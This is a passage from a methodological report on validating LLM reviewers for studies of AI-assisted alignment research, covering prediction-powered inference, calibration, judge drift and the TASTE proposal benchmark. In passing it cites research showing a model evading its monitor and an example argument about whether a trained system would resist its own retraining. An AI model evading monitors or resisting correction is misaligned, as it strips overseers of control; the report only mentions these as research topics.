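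The ratings used for the correction must also be separate from any used to choose the model or the prompt. If the researchers try ten prompts and keep the one whose errors differ least between the arms on 40 rated papers, that difference is small partly by luck, and a correction based on the same 40 papers will tend to be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states more generally that prediction-powered inference is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for the inference.

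Setting ratings aside for tuning is wasteful when there are so few. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers an alternative that works like cross-validation. To apply it to prompts, the study would split the rated papers into, say, five groups, choose a prompt using four of them, measure its errors on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been used for testing. This uses every rating for both tuning and testing, but never tests a prompt on ratings that helped choose it. Zrnic and Candès found cross-prediction consistently more powerful than setting aside some labels for training. The study would have up to five prompts and would need to average their scores on the unrated papers, which is clumsy but inexpensive.

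### Ranking papers and placing them on the experts' scale

An LLM reviewer can put papers in roughly the right order but at the wrong points on the scale. In the test by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average human score but averaged 6.8 where the humans averaged 4.3. Calibration corrects the placement. A score is perfectly calibrated if

average expert rating of papers with score s = s

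for every value of s. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, study two ways to get closer to this with a small set of labels. Linear calibration fits a straight line that predicts the expert rating from the score. Isotonic calibration fits a step function that may rise by any amount, or stay flat, but never falls. To fit it, one sorts the papers by score and averages neighbours wherever a higher-scored paper has a lower expert rating.

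Here is an invented example with four papers:

| Review score | Expert rating | Linear calibration | Isotonic calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 6.7 | 7 |

The line is 0.3 + 0.8 × score. The isotonic version gives the two middle papers the same corrected score because the experts ranked them in the opposite order from the reviewer. It suits a reviewer whose 6s and 7s indicate the same quality but whose 8s indicate much higher quality. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that, as labels accumulate, no other non-decreasing transformation of the score gives a more precise estimate of the average. With 20 papers, however, many of the steps will be noise, so a line seems safer.

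Neither method can repair a bad ranking. If the reviewer gives a strong paper and a weak paper the same score, calibration leaves their scores equal. Researchers should check the fit on papers they did not use to build it, by grouping those papers by calibrated score and comparing each group's average calibrated score with the experts' average score for the same papers.

### Why one curve for both arms can preserve the bias

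A calibration curve takes only the score as input, so it gives the same corrected score to an assisted paper and an unassisted paper that both got a 7. If the assisted paper got its 7 partly through smoother prose, the curve cannot remove that advantage.

In an invented study, each arm has 120 papers, and experts have rated 20 of them. Within each arm, the LLM reviewer's scores and the expert ratings both have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 1.0. Assisted papers score 0.6 points higher on average than unassisted ones. But the reviewer overrates assisted papers by an average of 0.5 points and unassisted ones by 0.1, so the gap in expert ratings would be only 0.2 points.

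A uniform correction based on both arms together would subtract 0.3 from every score and leave the gap at 0.6. A line fitted to both arms together has a slope of about 0.76 and would shrink the gap to 0.46, still more than twice the right answer. This shrinkage is unrelated to the bias, since the line would shrink a real gap just as much. The calibration could still look fine overall, because the line's errors in the two arms would roughly offset each other. The problem is visible only if the calibration is checked separately in each arm.

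A curve fitted to ordinary conference papers has the same defect and is harder to check, because its sample contains none of the study's assisted papers. Estimating each arm's error from its own expert ratings fixes the defect.

### The correction in prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning system. For an average, it is very simple. In one arm,

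corrected average = average score on unrated papers − average (score − expert rating) on rated papers

The term after the minus sign estimates how much the reviewer overrates that arm's papers. Because the rated papers are a random sample, their average error matches the whole arm's apart from chance. The corrected average is therefore unbiased as an estimate of what the experts would have said, no matter how bad the reviewer is. Subtracting one arm from the other gives

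corrected gap = raw gap − (average error, assisted − average error, unassisted)

In the invented study, if the 20 ratings per arm happen to show exactly the errors above, this is 0.6 − (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.2.

The two averages in each arm come from different papers, so their variances add:

variance for one arm = (variance of scores)/(unrated papers) + (variance of errors)/(rated papers)

The variance for each arm is 2.25/100 + 1.00/20 = 0.0725. The variance of the corrected gap is twice that, 0.145, so its standard error is √0.145 = 0.38 points. With only the experts' 20 ratings per arm and no LLM reviewer, the standard error would be √(2 × 2.25/20) = 0.47 points.

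The 95% interval for the corrected gap runs from about −0.55 to 0.95, so the study doesn't show whether AI assistance helped. The raw scores of the unrated papers would have given an interval from 0.18 to 1.02, which would have suggested a clear benefit. That interval is narrower mainly because it ignores the uncertainty about the reviewer's errors.

It is better to subtract the estimated difference in errors between the arms whether or not it is significant, because a small sample can be consistent with equal errors and also with quite unequal ones. In the invented study, the difference in errors is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.32, so researchers who corrected only for significant differences would report the raw gap of 0.6. Testing whether the errors differ is still worth doing. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment in which an LLM graded the work, includes such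 a test. The grades on one task correlated at 0.65 with word count, and a comparison with human graders was consistent with similar errors in all conditions.

The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues assumes that the LLM reviewer was not fitted to the rated papers and that the rated and unrated papers come from the same distribution, which random sampling within each arm ensures. The interval also relies on a large-sample approximation, and 20 papers is a small sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe intervals that don't use this approximation.

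### How much a good reviewer saves

The saving depends almost entirely on how closely the reviewer tracks the experts within each arm. If r is the correlation between scores and expert ratings, and both have the same standard deviation, then

variance of errors = 2 × (variance of ratings) × (1 − r)

An error variance of 1.0 in the invented study corresponds to an r of 0.78, which is optimistic. The noise ceiling for the average of about four ICLR reviewers was roughly 0.81, so an LLM reviewer would have to be nearly perfect to reach 0.78 against a similar panel, and it could not reach 0.78 against a single such expert. With 100 unrated and 20 rated papers per arm, the correction gives a more precise estimate than the experts alone only if r is above 0.6, which GPT-5 barely exceeds at 0.62.

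*PPI++* (2023) removes the risk of doing much worse than the experts alone by giving a weak reviewer less weight:

corrected average = average expert rating + λ × (average score on unrated papers − average score on rated papers)

With λ = 0, the LLM reviewer has no influence, and with λ = 1 this is the original formula. The value that minimises the variance is

λ = r × (SD of ratings / SD of scores) / (1 + rated papers/unrated papers)

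The standard error is then the experts-only standard error multiplied by √(1 − r²/(1 + rated/unrated)). For the invented study, where the experts alone give 0.47, the results are:

| Correlation with experts | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ | Ratings per arm for the same precision from experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 22 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 25 |
| 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 29 |
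| 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 62 |

With a reviewer as good as GPT-5, 20 expert ratings would be as informative as about 29 without it, a useful but modest gain. More unrated papers would add little. Even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard error in the original example from 0.38 to 0.32, because the correction still depends on 20 expert ratings per arm.

The researchers have to estimate λ, and 20 papers give only a rough estimate. They can pool the two arms to make the estimate more stable. Sharing λ doesn't bring the bias back, because λ multiplies the difference between the average scores of rated and unrated papers in the same arm, and that difference is zero apart from chance. The averages still have to be calculated separately for each arm.

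Van der Laan and van der Laan point out that the original formula also wastes information by leaving the rated papers out of the average score. Using all 120 papers would reduce the standard error from 0.38 to 0.35 without any more ratings. They also show that linear calibration followed by averaging gives nearly the same result as *PPI++* in large samples, so fitting a separate line in each arm is nearly equivalent to applying *PPI++* in each arm.

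### Correcting acceptance rates

Some studies may prefer a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether experts would accept the paper. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct such judgments with a 1978 formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true acceptance rate = (LLM's acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

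Sensitivity is the share of acceptable papers that the LLM accepts, and specificity is the share of unacceptable papers that it rejects. On ICLR 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer of Lu and colleagues had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 48%. If it accepted 60% of a study's papers, the corrected acceptance rate would be (0.60 + 0.48 − 1)/(0.83 + 0.48 − 1), or 26%.

The calibration papers don't need to have the same mix of good and bad papers as the study, which is an advantage over prediction-powered inference. But sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style could break this assumption, and AI assistance changes both. Dividing by 0.31 multiplies any remaining error by more than three. If style alone raised the assisted arm's acceptance rate by 5 percentage points, the corrected rate would be 16 points too high.

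Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which this reversed a comparison. Two LLM judges marked answers to benchmark questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which play the part of the two arms. The judges' sensitivity and specificity differed between the models. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the judge the estimates were:

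| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judgments | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| *PPI++* with separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made an already wrong estimate much worse, and its interval excluded zero. *PPI++* got the direction right but overshot, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value. For Gemma's answers, the judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09, barely above the 1 expected from guessing, so no correction can get much information from its judgments.

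On mathematics questions, the models were almost tied, and the test found no significant difference in the judge's performance. The shared correction still gave a significant difference of 8.9 points, while *PPI++* gave 0.9, with an interval that included zero. Fiedler recommends reporting which estimator a study used, whether the groups shared calibration labels, how many labels there were, and how well the judge did on each group, with intervals. For a speedup study, that means publishing the reviewer's average error in each arm next to the raw and corrected gaps.

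Sometimes it is better to drop the LLM and use the human labels directly. Lee and colleagues compare this with using the same number of labels to correct an LLM. Their condition for the LLM to help implies that, if its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

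Their formula extends to rating scales. In a simulation with six levels, from strong reject to strong accept, an LLM that avoided extreme scores put 312 of 1,000 papers in the weak-accept category, where 250 belonged. Correcting with 200 labelled papers brought this down to 265. But a six-level scale requires estimating 30 separate error rates, far too many for 20 ratings per arm. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice for average scores.

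### The alternative annotator test

Another approach asks whether the LLM can simply take an expert's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, require at least three people who have each rated the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one expert at a time. For each paper, it compares the LLM's distance from the remaining experts' ratings with the left-out expert's distance. This gives two proportions: how often the LLM was at least as close, and how often the expert was. The LLM wins against that expert if

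share for the LLM > share for the expert − ε

by a statistically significant margin, after a correction for running several tests. The allowance ε reflects the fact that the LLM is cheaper. An LLM that wins against at least half of the experts passes. In ten datasets, which did not all require expert annotators, at least one of the six LLMs tested passed on nine.

Getting three ratings for each of 50 papers would take 150 ratings, compared with 40 in the invented study, and few experts would read 50 papers. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops the requirement that everyone rate the same items. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws a few human ratings for each, and replaces one of them with the LLM's. The LLM passes if raters in the mixed panels agree with each other about as well as raters in the all-human panels. About 100 items are often enough, and LLMs passed in roughly half of the real-data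 setups.

Both tests measure accuracy paper by paper, so they are a reasonable way to choose a reviewer, but they don't protect against differential bias. An LLM reviewer that scored every assisted paper 0.3 points above the expert consensus and every unassisted paper 0.3 points below it would add 0.6 points to the gap between the arms. It would still pass easily, even if the test were run separately in each arm, because a typical NeurIPS reviewer differs from the consensus by about a point.

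### When the experts share a bias

All of these methods treat the experts' judgment as the truth, so a bias that most experts share carries over into the result. If the experts in the invented study gave assisted papers 0.3 extra points for polish unrelated to the research, the true gap would be −0.1, not the corrected 0.2. Mozer and Miratrix state that their correction removes errors introduced by the model but reproduces those of the human raters. In the alternative annotator test, a bias that the LLM shares with the experts counts in its favour, because it brings the LLM's scores closer to theirs.

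An experiment might reveal the problem, though more ratings from the same kind of expert won't. The researchers could repeat the polishing test with experts, randomly assigning each one to rate either the original or the polished version of an unassisted paper. The difference between the two sets of ratings would show how much polish affects the experts' judgments. The researchers should decide whether to count polish as quality before seeing the results.

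### When the reviewer or the papers change

Expert ratings don't depend on the reviewer's model, so researchers can still use them when the provider replaces it. They can't reuse the old error estimates, because the new model may make different errors. Suppose a new model gives the invented study a raw gap of 0.3, and overrates assisted papers by 0.2 and unassisted ones by 0.1. The corrected gap is still 0.2, but if the researchers subtracted the old model's difference in errors, 0.4, they would get −0.1. They need to rescore every paper with the new model, including those the experts rated, and recalculate the correction.

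In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested how much a model update can change scores by having three pairs of older and newer open-weight models score machine-learning proposals derived from conference submissions. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though its written comments were still specific to each one. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a set of 48 test proposals, but on a broader pool the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

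Zhang and Yang sort such changes into three kinds:

| Change | What happens to the scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | All shift together, and the order stays the same | Recalibrate |
| Order | Papers change places | Score everything again |
| Resolution | Most papers get the same score | Don't use the new model |

They propose making about 200 scoring calls on a fixed set of proposals to identify the kind of change before using the new model. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data and have tried them on only two later pairs, so the procedure is promising but not yet established. A collapse like Mistral's would not bias a *PPI++* estimate, but λ would fall towards zero and the study would rely almost entirely on its experts.

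The judge may also be updated without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes detecting such updates by regularly rescoring a fixed set of items that already have human labels. Because neither the items nor their labels change, any lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge.

This check uses a fixed set of papers, so it can't detect a change in the papers being studied. *PromptOps* (2026) warns that a judge can lose its agreement with humans when the cases it evaluates change, even if its model stays the same. During a year-long speedup study, participants will switch to newer AI assistants, and the assisted papers may acquire new habits of style that the reviewer rewards or penalises. The expert sample should therefore cover the whole study, and a correction from last year's study should not be applied to this year's papers.

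## Does validity on machine-learning papers carry over to safety research?

Almost all the evidence that LLM reviewers can track expert judgment comes from machine-learning conferences. A speedup study in alignment research would use them on other topics, often on less finished work, and would compare them with experts who value different things in a paper. If a reviewer tracks those experts badly, the study's own expert ratings will show it, and a correction such as *PPI++* will give the reviewer's scores little weight. But by then the researchers will have chosen the reviewer and decided how many expert ratings to pay for, so they need a rough estimate beforehand of how much of the agreement will carry over to alignment research.

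### What changes and what stays the same

A typical conference paper proposes a method and measures it on existing benchmarks. Safety papers do this too, but some forecast how future systems will behave, which nobody can check yet. Conferences publish thousands of reviews of benchmark papers, so LLMs have probably seen far more expert judgments of those papers than of forecasts.

The output may also differ in form, because participants in a study that lasts a few days may hand in proposals or drafts. A reviewer that penalises missing experiments will mark down every draft, which may leave little room on the scale to separate good drafts from bad ones.

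Review scores that are valid for machine-learning papers may not be valid for safety research, because experts in the two fields judge papers partly by different criteria. Conference reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution, while safety researchers also ask whether a result would help reduce risk from AI. A careful method that gains two points on a benchmark may deserve a conference paper but make no difference to safety, while a crude demonstration that a model can evade its monitor might change what developers do.

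None of this needs to affect repeatability, which depends on the model and the text but not on what experts want. Suppose that a reviewer's score measures only rigour, plus a little run noise, and that experts in the two settings rate papers as follows (the weights are invented):

conference rating = 0.80 × rigour + 0.60 × relevance

safety rating = 0.28 × rigour + 0.96 × relevance

If rigour and relevance are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the score's correlation with expert ratings is about 0.80 at the conference and 0.28 in the safety study. Its intraclass correlation (ICC) is the same in both.

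### Validity across academic fields

Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, has run large tests of how well LLMs score research in different fields. The tests use the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national exercise in which experts rate research from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour.

Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini, now an old model, score up to 200 articles in each of the REF's 34 fields. The model scored each article 30 times from its title and abstract, and they averaged the results. Because the REF had destroyed its scores for individual articles, they compared the model's scores with the average rating of the submitting department. Usually, half of a field's articles came from its best-rated departments and half from its worst.

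The correlation was 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience. Correlations were generally strongest in the health and physical sciences and weakest in the arts and humanities, with a correlation of 0.08 in philosophy. Clinical medicine was an exception among the health sciences at −0.12, and a partly different sample of articles gave almost the same result.

In philosophy, the LLM review score was highly repeatable but had almost no validity. Even if a single run had an ICC of only 0.3, the average of 30 runs would have a repeatability of 0.93, so more runs could not have made the score valid.

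The correlation varies between fields partly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The gap between the best and worst departments was 1.7 stars in psychology but much smaller in some other fields, and a wider gap raises the correlation. Psychology's best-rated department also submitted mostly neuroscience, while the worst-rated submitted social science. Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that ChatGPT may have scored the more technical work higher because it was technical. If so, the correlation of 0.78 partly reflects a topic preference that happened to match the ratings.

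Researchers have suggested that authors in clinical medicine write cautiously because doctors may act on their findings, and that ChatGPT undervalues cautious abstracts. This would fit the penalty for hedging in conference papers. Safety researchers often have similar reasons to be careful about their claims, so an LLM reviewer might undervalue their papers too.

It isn't clear which of these fields alignment research most resembles. Experiments on models are close to engineering, where the correlations were fairly good, but conceptual alignment work is closer to philosophy. A single correlation for "safety research" could therefore hide that the LLM reviewer works for only part of a study's output.

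Validity also depends on the type of document. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) gave the same model a different REF document, in which a department describes its research environment. Theology and religious studies, one of the arts and humanities fields, now had a correlation of 0.76, and sociology had the highest, 0.79. Classics had no significant correlation. How well a model scores one type of document is therefore weak evidence of how well it will score another, even in the same field.

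### Topic preferences and the case for rankings

A reviewer can also favour certain topics within a field. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two open-weight models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life sciences journals. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively high scores to research on viruses, and Gemma 3 27B to research that used machine learning. Thelwall had no expert ratings of the articles, so he couldn't tell which model was wrong, but the models ranked topics differently, so they can't both match the experts. Each model's preferences also changed when it scored the full text instead of the abstract.

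If participants in a speedup study choose their own topics, AI assistance may steer them towards topics that the LLM reviewer likes. Giving both arms the same set of topics prevents this, but the reviewer's preferences about style could still affect the scores. In Thelwall's data, the word "we" appeared in 56% of the articles that GPT-OSS-120B scored above the median and 39% of those it scored below, though this may partly reflect differences between fields.

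The advice from this work is to average repeated scores and use only the resulting ranking. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, including Thelwall, explain in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) that LLM scores bunch together and usually run higher than human ones. A score of 3.05 means almost nothing without its position in the set, such as the top 10%. A speedup study could follow this advice by ranking the outputs of both arms together and reporting how often an assisted output ranks above an unassisted one. Uniform inflation doesn't affect ranks, but ranking discards the size of the differences, and a reviewer that favours assisted work will still rank it too high.

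Langfeldt and colleagues also found that three models' scores on 58 articles from one department correlated moderately with internal expert ratings, whether the models read the full text or only the title and abstract. They conclude that the models guess a paper's quality instead of evaluating it. This is worrying for speedup studies because an abstract contains a paper's claims but little of its evidence, and an AI assistant can rewrite one in minutes. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may make better use of the full text. A speedup study can check for the problem by also scoring some papers from their abstracts alone. If those scores match the full-text scores, the experiments probably have little effect on the review.

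An LLM may be able to separate very good work from the rest by guessing from the abstract. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) reports that several models could tell expert-recommended articles from others, but struggled to distinguish levels of quality among the recommended ones.

### How TASTE collected expert judgments

The most direct evidence about safety research comes from Anthropic's Fellows Program, which funds four-month research projects. *TASTE* ("The AI Safety Taste Evaluation"; Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two proposals for empirical safety research an experienced researcher prefers.

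Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 135 proposals, three short ones for each of 45 questions. To get the questions, the team gave it 93 human-written proposals and had it work out a question that might have motivated each one, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test's designers had not thought of. The team then filtered these questions and added some of their own. The model's proposals came from a long process of generating, selecting and polishing.

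Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, rated the proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical LLM idea, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. Four researchers rated each question's three proposals and reported whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their own ratings. Because the pairs did not talk to each other, Baig and colleagues could use one pair's ratings to check the other's:

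| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% |
| After discussion, strong confidence, ratings at least 2 apart | 83% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the researchers' initial preferences barely predicted their colleagues' preferences. Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher was strongly confident after discussion, so the team kept only those labels. The last two figures are imprecise because they come from about 60 and 20 comparisons.

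To get more pairs, the team also compared proposals for different questions. A pair qualified if one researcher had rated both proposals with strong confidence after discussion and put them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, 74 with proposals for different questions and 18 for the same question.

Often no other researcher had rated both proposals in a pair. So the team took a rating of each proposal from someone outside the first researcher's discussion, and checked whether the two ratings ranked the proposals in the same order as the label. The order matched for 77% of the 85 testable pairs, which is the benchmark's estimate of human accuracy. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

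### How far 60% is from guessing

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, at 60%. Kimi K3 got 59%, Claude Opus 5 got 51%, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 48%. The team gave each model every pair in both orders, with and without the motivating questions, and averaged its answers.

The standard error of 60% on 92 pairs is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) = 0.051

so the 95% interval is about 10 percentage points either way, from 50% to 70%. The result is compatible with an ability close to zero and also with one not far below the human estimate, which has an interval of about 9 points either way itself.

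Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, which averaged 52%. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was not just lucky, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned more, and from 46% to 58% when it rated one proposal at a time, as an LLM reviewer in a speedup study would.

The 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, so the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Four proposals appear in 40 of the pairs. Without those pairs, Fable 5's accuracy is 62% and the human estimate falls to about 70%, which cuts the gap from 17 points to 8. Models plausibly trail experts on this task, but that conclusion rests on very little data.

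A rough calculation puts these results on the same scale as the conference results. If ratings and scores are normally distributed and correlate at r, then for two proposals whose ratings are g standard deviations apart,

accuracy = Φ( r × g / √(2(1 − r²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ratings in the full TASTE dataset have a standard deviation of about 0.93, so a two-point gap makes g about 2.1. The human accuracy of 77% then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between two researchers, and Fable 5's 60% to a correlation of about 0.17, with a range from 0 to 0.33. GPT-5's correlation of 0.62 with the average of about four ICLR reviewers is equivalent to about 0.44 with a single reviewer. That would give an accuracy of about 77% on TASTE, which none of the models came close to.

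This suggests that validity on conference papers may not carry over to safety research. But TASTE differs from conference papers in form as well as topic, so the drop could come from judging short proposals rather than the change in topic. GPT-5's figure also comes from only 50 papers.

### Where the models went wrong

The models did much worse when both proposals answered the same question:

| | All pairs | Different questions, shown | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden |
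|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Researchers | 77% | 76% | 82% | – |

Researchers and models received the same instructions to ignore how closely a proposal answered the question, but the models often chose the proposal that answered it more closely. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of these five models by 17 points on average, but only to about the level of guessing.

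This is a problem for speedup studies, where all participants may have the same brief. If an AI assistant makes their work follow the brief more literally, the reviewer's preference will bias the comparison between assisted and unassisted work. Hiding the brief from the reviewer is an easy precaution, unless following it is part of what the experts are rating. With only 18 pairs in these columns, the 17-point gain amounts to about three pairs, so researchers should test the precaution on their own material.

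The models also seemed to differ from the researchers on what matters. When the team asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more important for safety, their answers correlated with their own preferences at 0.56 to 0.83, but with the researchers' preferences at only 0.07 to 0.23. Their answers about novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, and hardly at all with the models' own. The models could apparently recognise something the researchers valued, but gave it little weight in their own preferences. This is another reason to collect separate ratings instead of one overall score. Expert labels can then determine how to weight them.

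Explaining the researchers' criteria also helps. Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' instructions and 60% with them. Adding examples of the researchers' past ratings had mixed effects, and the models' explanations suggest they used the examples to work out which techniques each researcher liked.

Opus 4.6 is another example of a model whose answers were repeatable but often wrong. Its stated probability that a proposal would win changed by only about 3 percentage points on average between runs, but its accuracy was 45%. Across all 19 models, however, those whose answers changed less when the proposals were reordered tended to be more accurate.

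### Did anyone have enough time to judge?

Readers of the study have objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. The models typically used no more than several thousand tokens of reasoning and judged from the prompt alone, without looking up related work.

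The objection is a good one when applied to the labels. The team used an LLM to classify the causes of 129 disagreements between researchers, and found that 17% came from someone misreading the proposal and 9% from someone not knowing the relevant prior work. More time would probably resolve many of these. It would help less with the 23% that came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

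Fable 5 improved with extra reasoning, which suggests that still more might help, but most of the other models showed no clear improvement. Nobody has shown how well the models would do with a literature search and an hour of work, both of which a speedup study could easily provide.

A related complaint is that the researchers could discuss the proposals while the models could not, so TASTE compares single models with people who had help from a colleague. One defence is that a capable reasoning model can raise and answer objections by itself, which should be a better use of its thinking budget than a scripted debate. This is plausible but needs testing. The newest model in the study dates from July 2026, and a limited search found no later results on the benchmark.

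### What confident labels measure

Keeping only confident labels made TASTE possible, but it means the benchmark measures whether a model agrees with experts when the experts find the choice clear. Among preferences between proposals for the same question, only about a fifth had strong confidence after discussion, and requiring a two-point gap removed most of those. A model that fails on clear choices will probably do no better on close ones, but a model that passes might still be useless for comparing outputs of similar quality, which a speedup study is likely to produce.

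The filter also biases the benchmark towards the views of confident people, and confidence is partly a personality trait. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and four of the ten supplied none. Others checked those labels, so TASTE doesn't reflect only one person's judgment.

A speedup study can borrow the discussion stage but should not discard uncertain ratings. The correction for differential bias needs expert ratings of a random sample from each arm. If experts are confident mainly about papers with obvious flaws, and AI assistance removes those flaws, dropping uncertain ratings would remove mostly assisted papers, and the remaining ones would no longer represent their arm. The researchers can instead use every rating in the main estimate, record the experts' confidence, and report how the result changes with it. They should also keep the ratings from before the discussion, because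 estimating the noise ceiling requires independent ratings.

### From proposals to finished work

A proposal has no results, so judging it means predicting whether the experiments will work and whether the results would be important. A reviewer of a finished paper can check the evidence. Models may be much better at checking evidence than at making predictions, since most of the AI reviewers' criticisms in the study by Kim and colleagues were correct. Models may therefore be able to review finished safety papers despite their poor accuracy on TASTE. But that poor accuracy casts doubt on their ability to judge importance, which matters for both proposals and finished papers.

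*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) aims to test the judgment of methods separately. It contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. This gives many more labels than TASTE, but the reviewers had read the finished papers, so a low score may reflect mistakes in carrying out a sound plan. The benchmark also leaves out relevance to safety. In a better test of transfer, the same safety experts would rate proposals and the resulting papers, and the LLM reviewer would score both.

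TASTE also can't show whether a reviewer favours AI-assisted work, because a model wrote every proposal in it. In a separate exercise, without a discussion stage or confidence ratings, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare model-written proposals with paraphrased human-written ones. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time too, so the result is mostly noise. If the experts in a speedup study agreed that little, the noise ceiling would be close to zero, and review scores would add almost nothing to the expert ratings however good the reviewer was.

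## How can a score be validated on conceptual alignment work?

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) got fairly good agreement among experts on conceptual work, even though no experiment can show who is right, by asking a narrower question than TASTE did. The experts read an argument and one critique of it, then rate how much damage the critique does. They can often do this without settling whether the argument's conclusion is true. The researchers in TASTE judged which of two proposals was better and barely agreed, although an experiment could eventually show which one worked.

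### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

One of Cooper and colleagues' examples is utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Philosophers have not settled whether it is correct, but they can agree that it runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite, and that this is a fair objection to someone who defends utilitarianism in general. The objection is nearly irrelevant to someone who defends it only for finite cases. An expert therefore needs to see a critique's context to rate it, and the rating then depends less on whether the expert is a utilitarian.

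Alignment arguments should work the same way. Suppose a paper argues that a system trained to accept correction will keep accepting it because training always rewarded doing so. A critic replies that training never included a case where the system could foresee its own retraining. Two experts may disagree about whether such a system would resist, but still agree that the critic challenges a premise the paper needs. If the paper already answers the point, both should score the critique lower.

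The resulting dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs texts called positions, which range from one line to a long essay, with critiques and expert ratings of the critiques. The positions come from books, blogs, philosophy coursework and similar sources, and language models wrote about half of the critiques in the first edition. A larger edition is part of a set of benchmarks that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) published for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The two editions use different measures of success, so their results are not interchangeable.

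| | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Rated critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques that Emery Cooper rated | 946 | 1,445 |

### The rubric, and a mistake by Claude Opus 4

Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Two of them, centrality and strength, do most of the work. Their product measures the damage to the position:

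damage = centrality × strength

A damage of 0.25 means that the critique should make someone who had found the position compelling a quarter less confident in it. Suppose the position is that Z follows from either X or Y, that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and that Z is therefore 75% likely. A critique that completely refutes X leaves Z at 50%, a third lower, so its centrality is 1/3 and its strength is 1. If the critique only halves the probability of X, Z falls to 62.5%, and the damage is 1/6.

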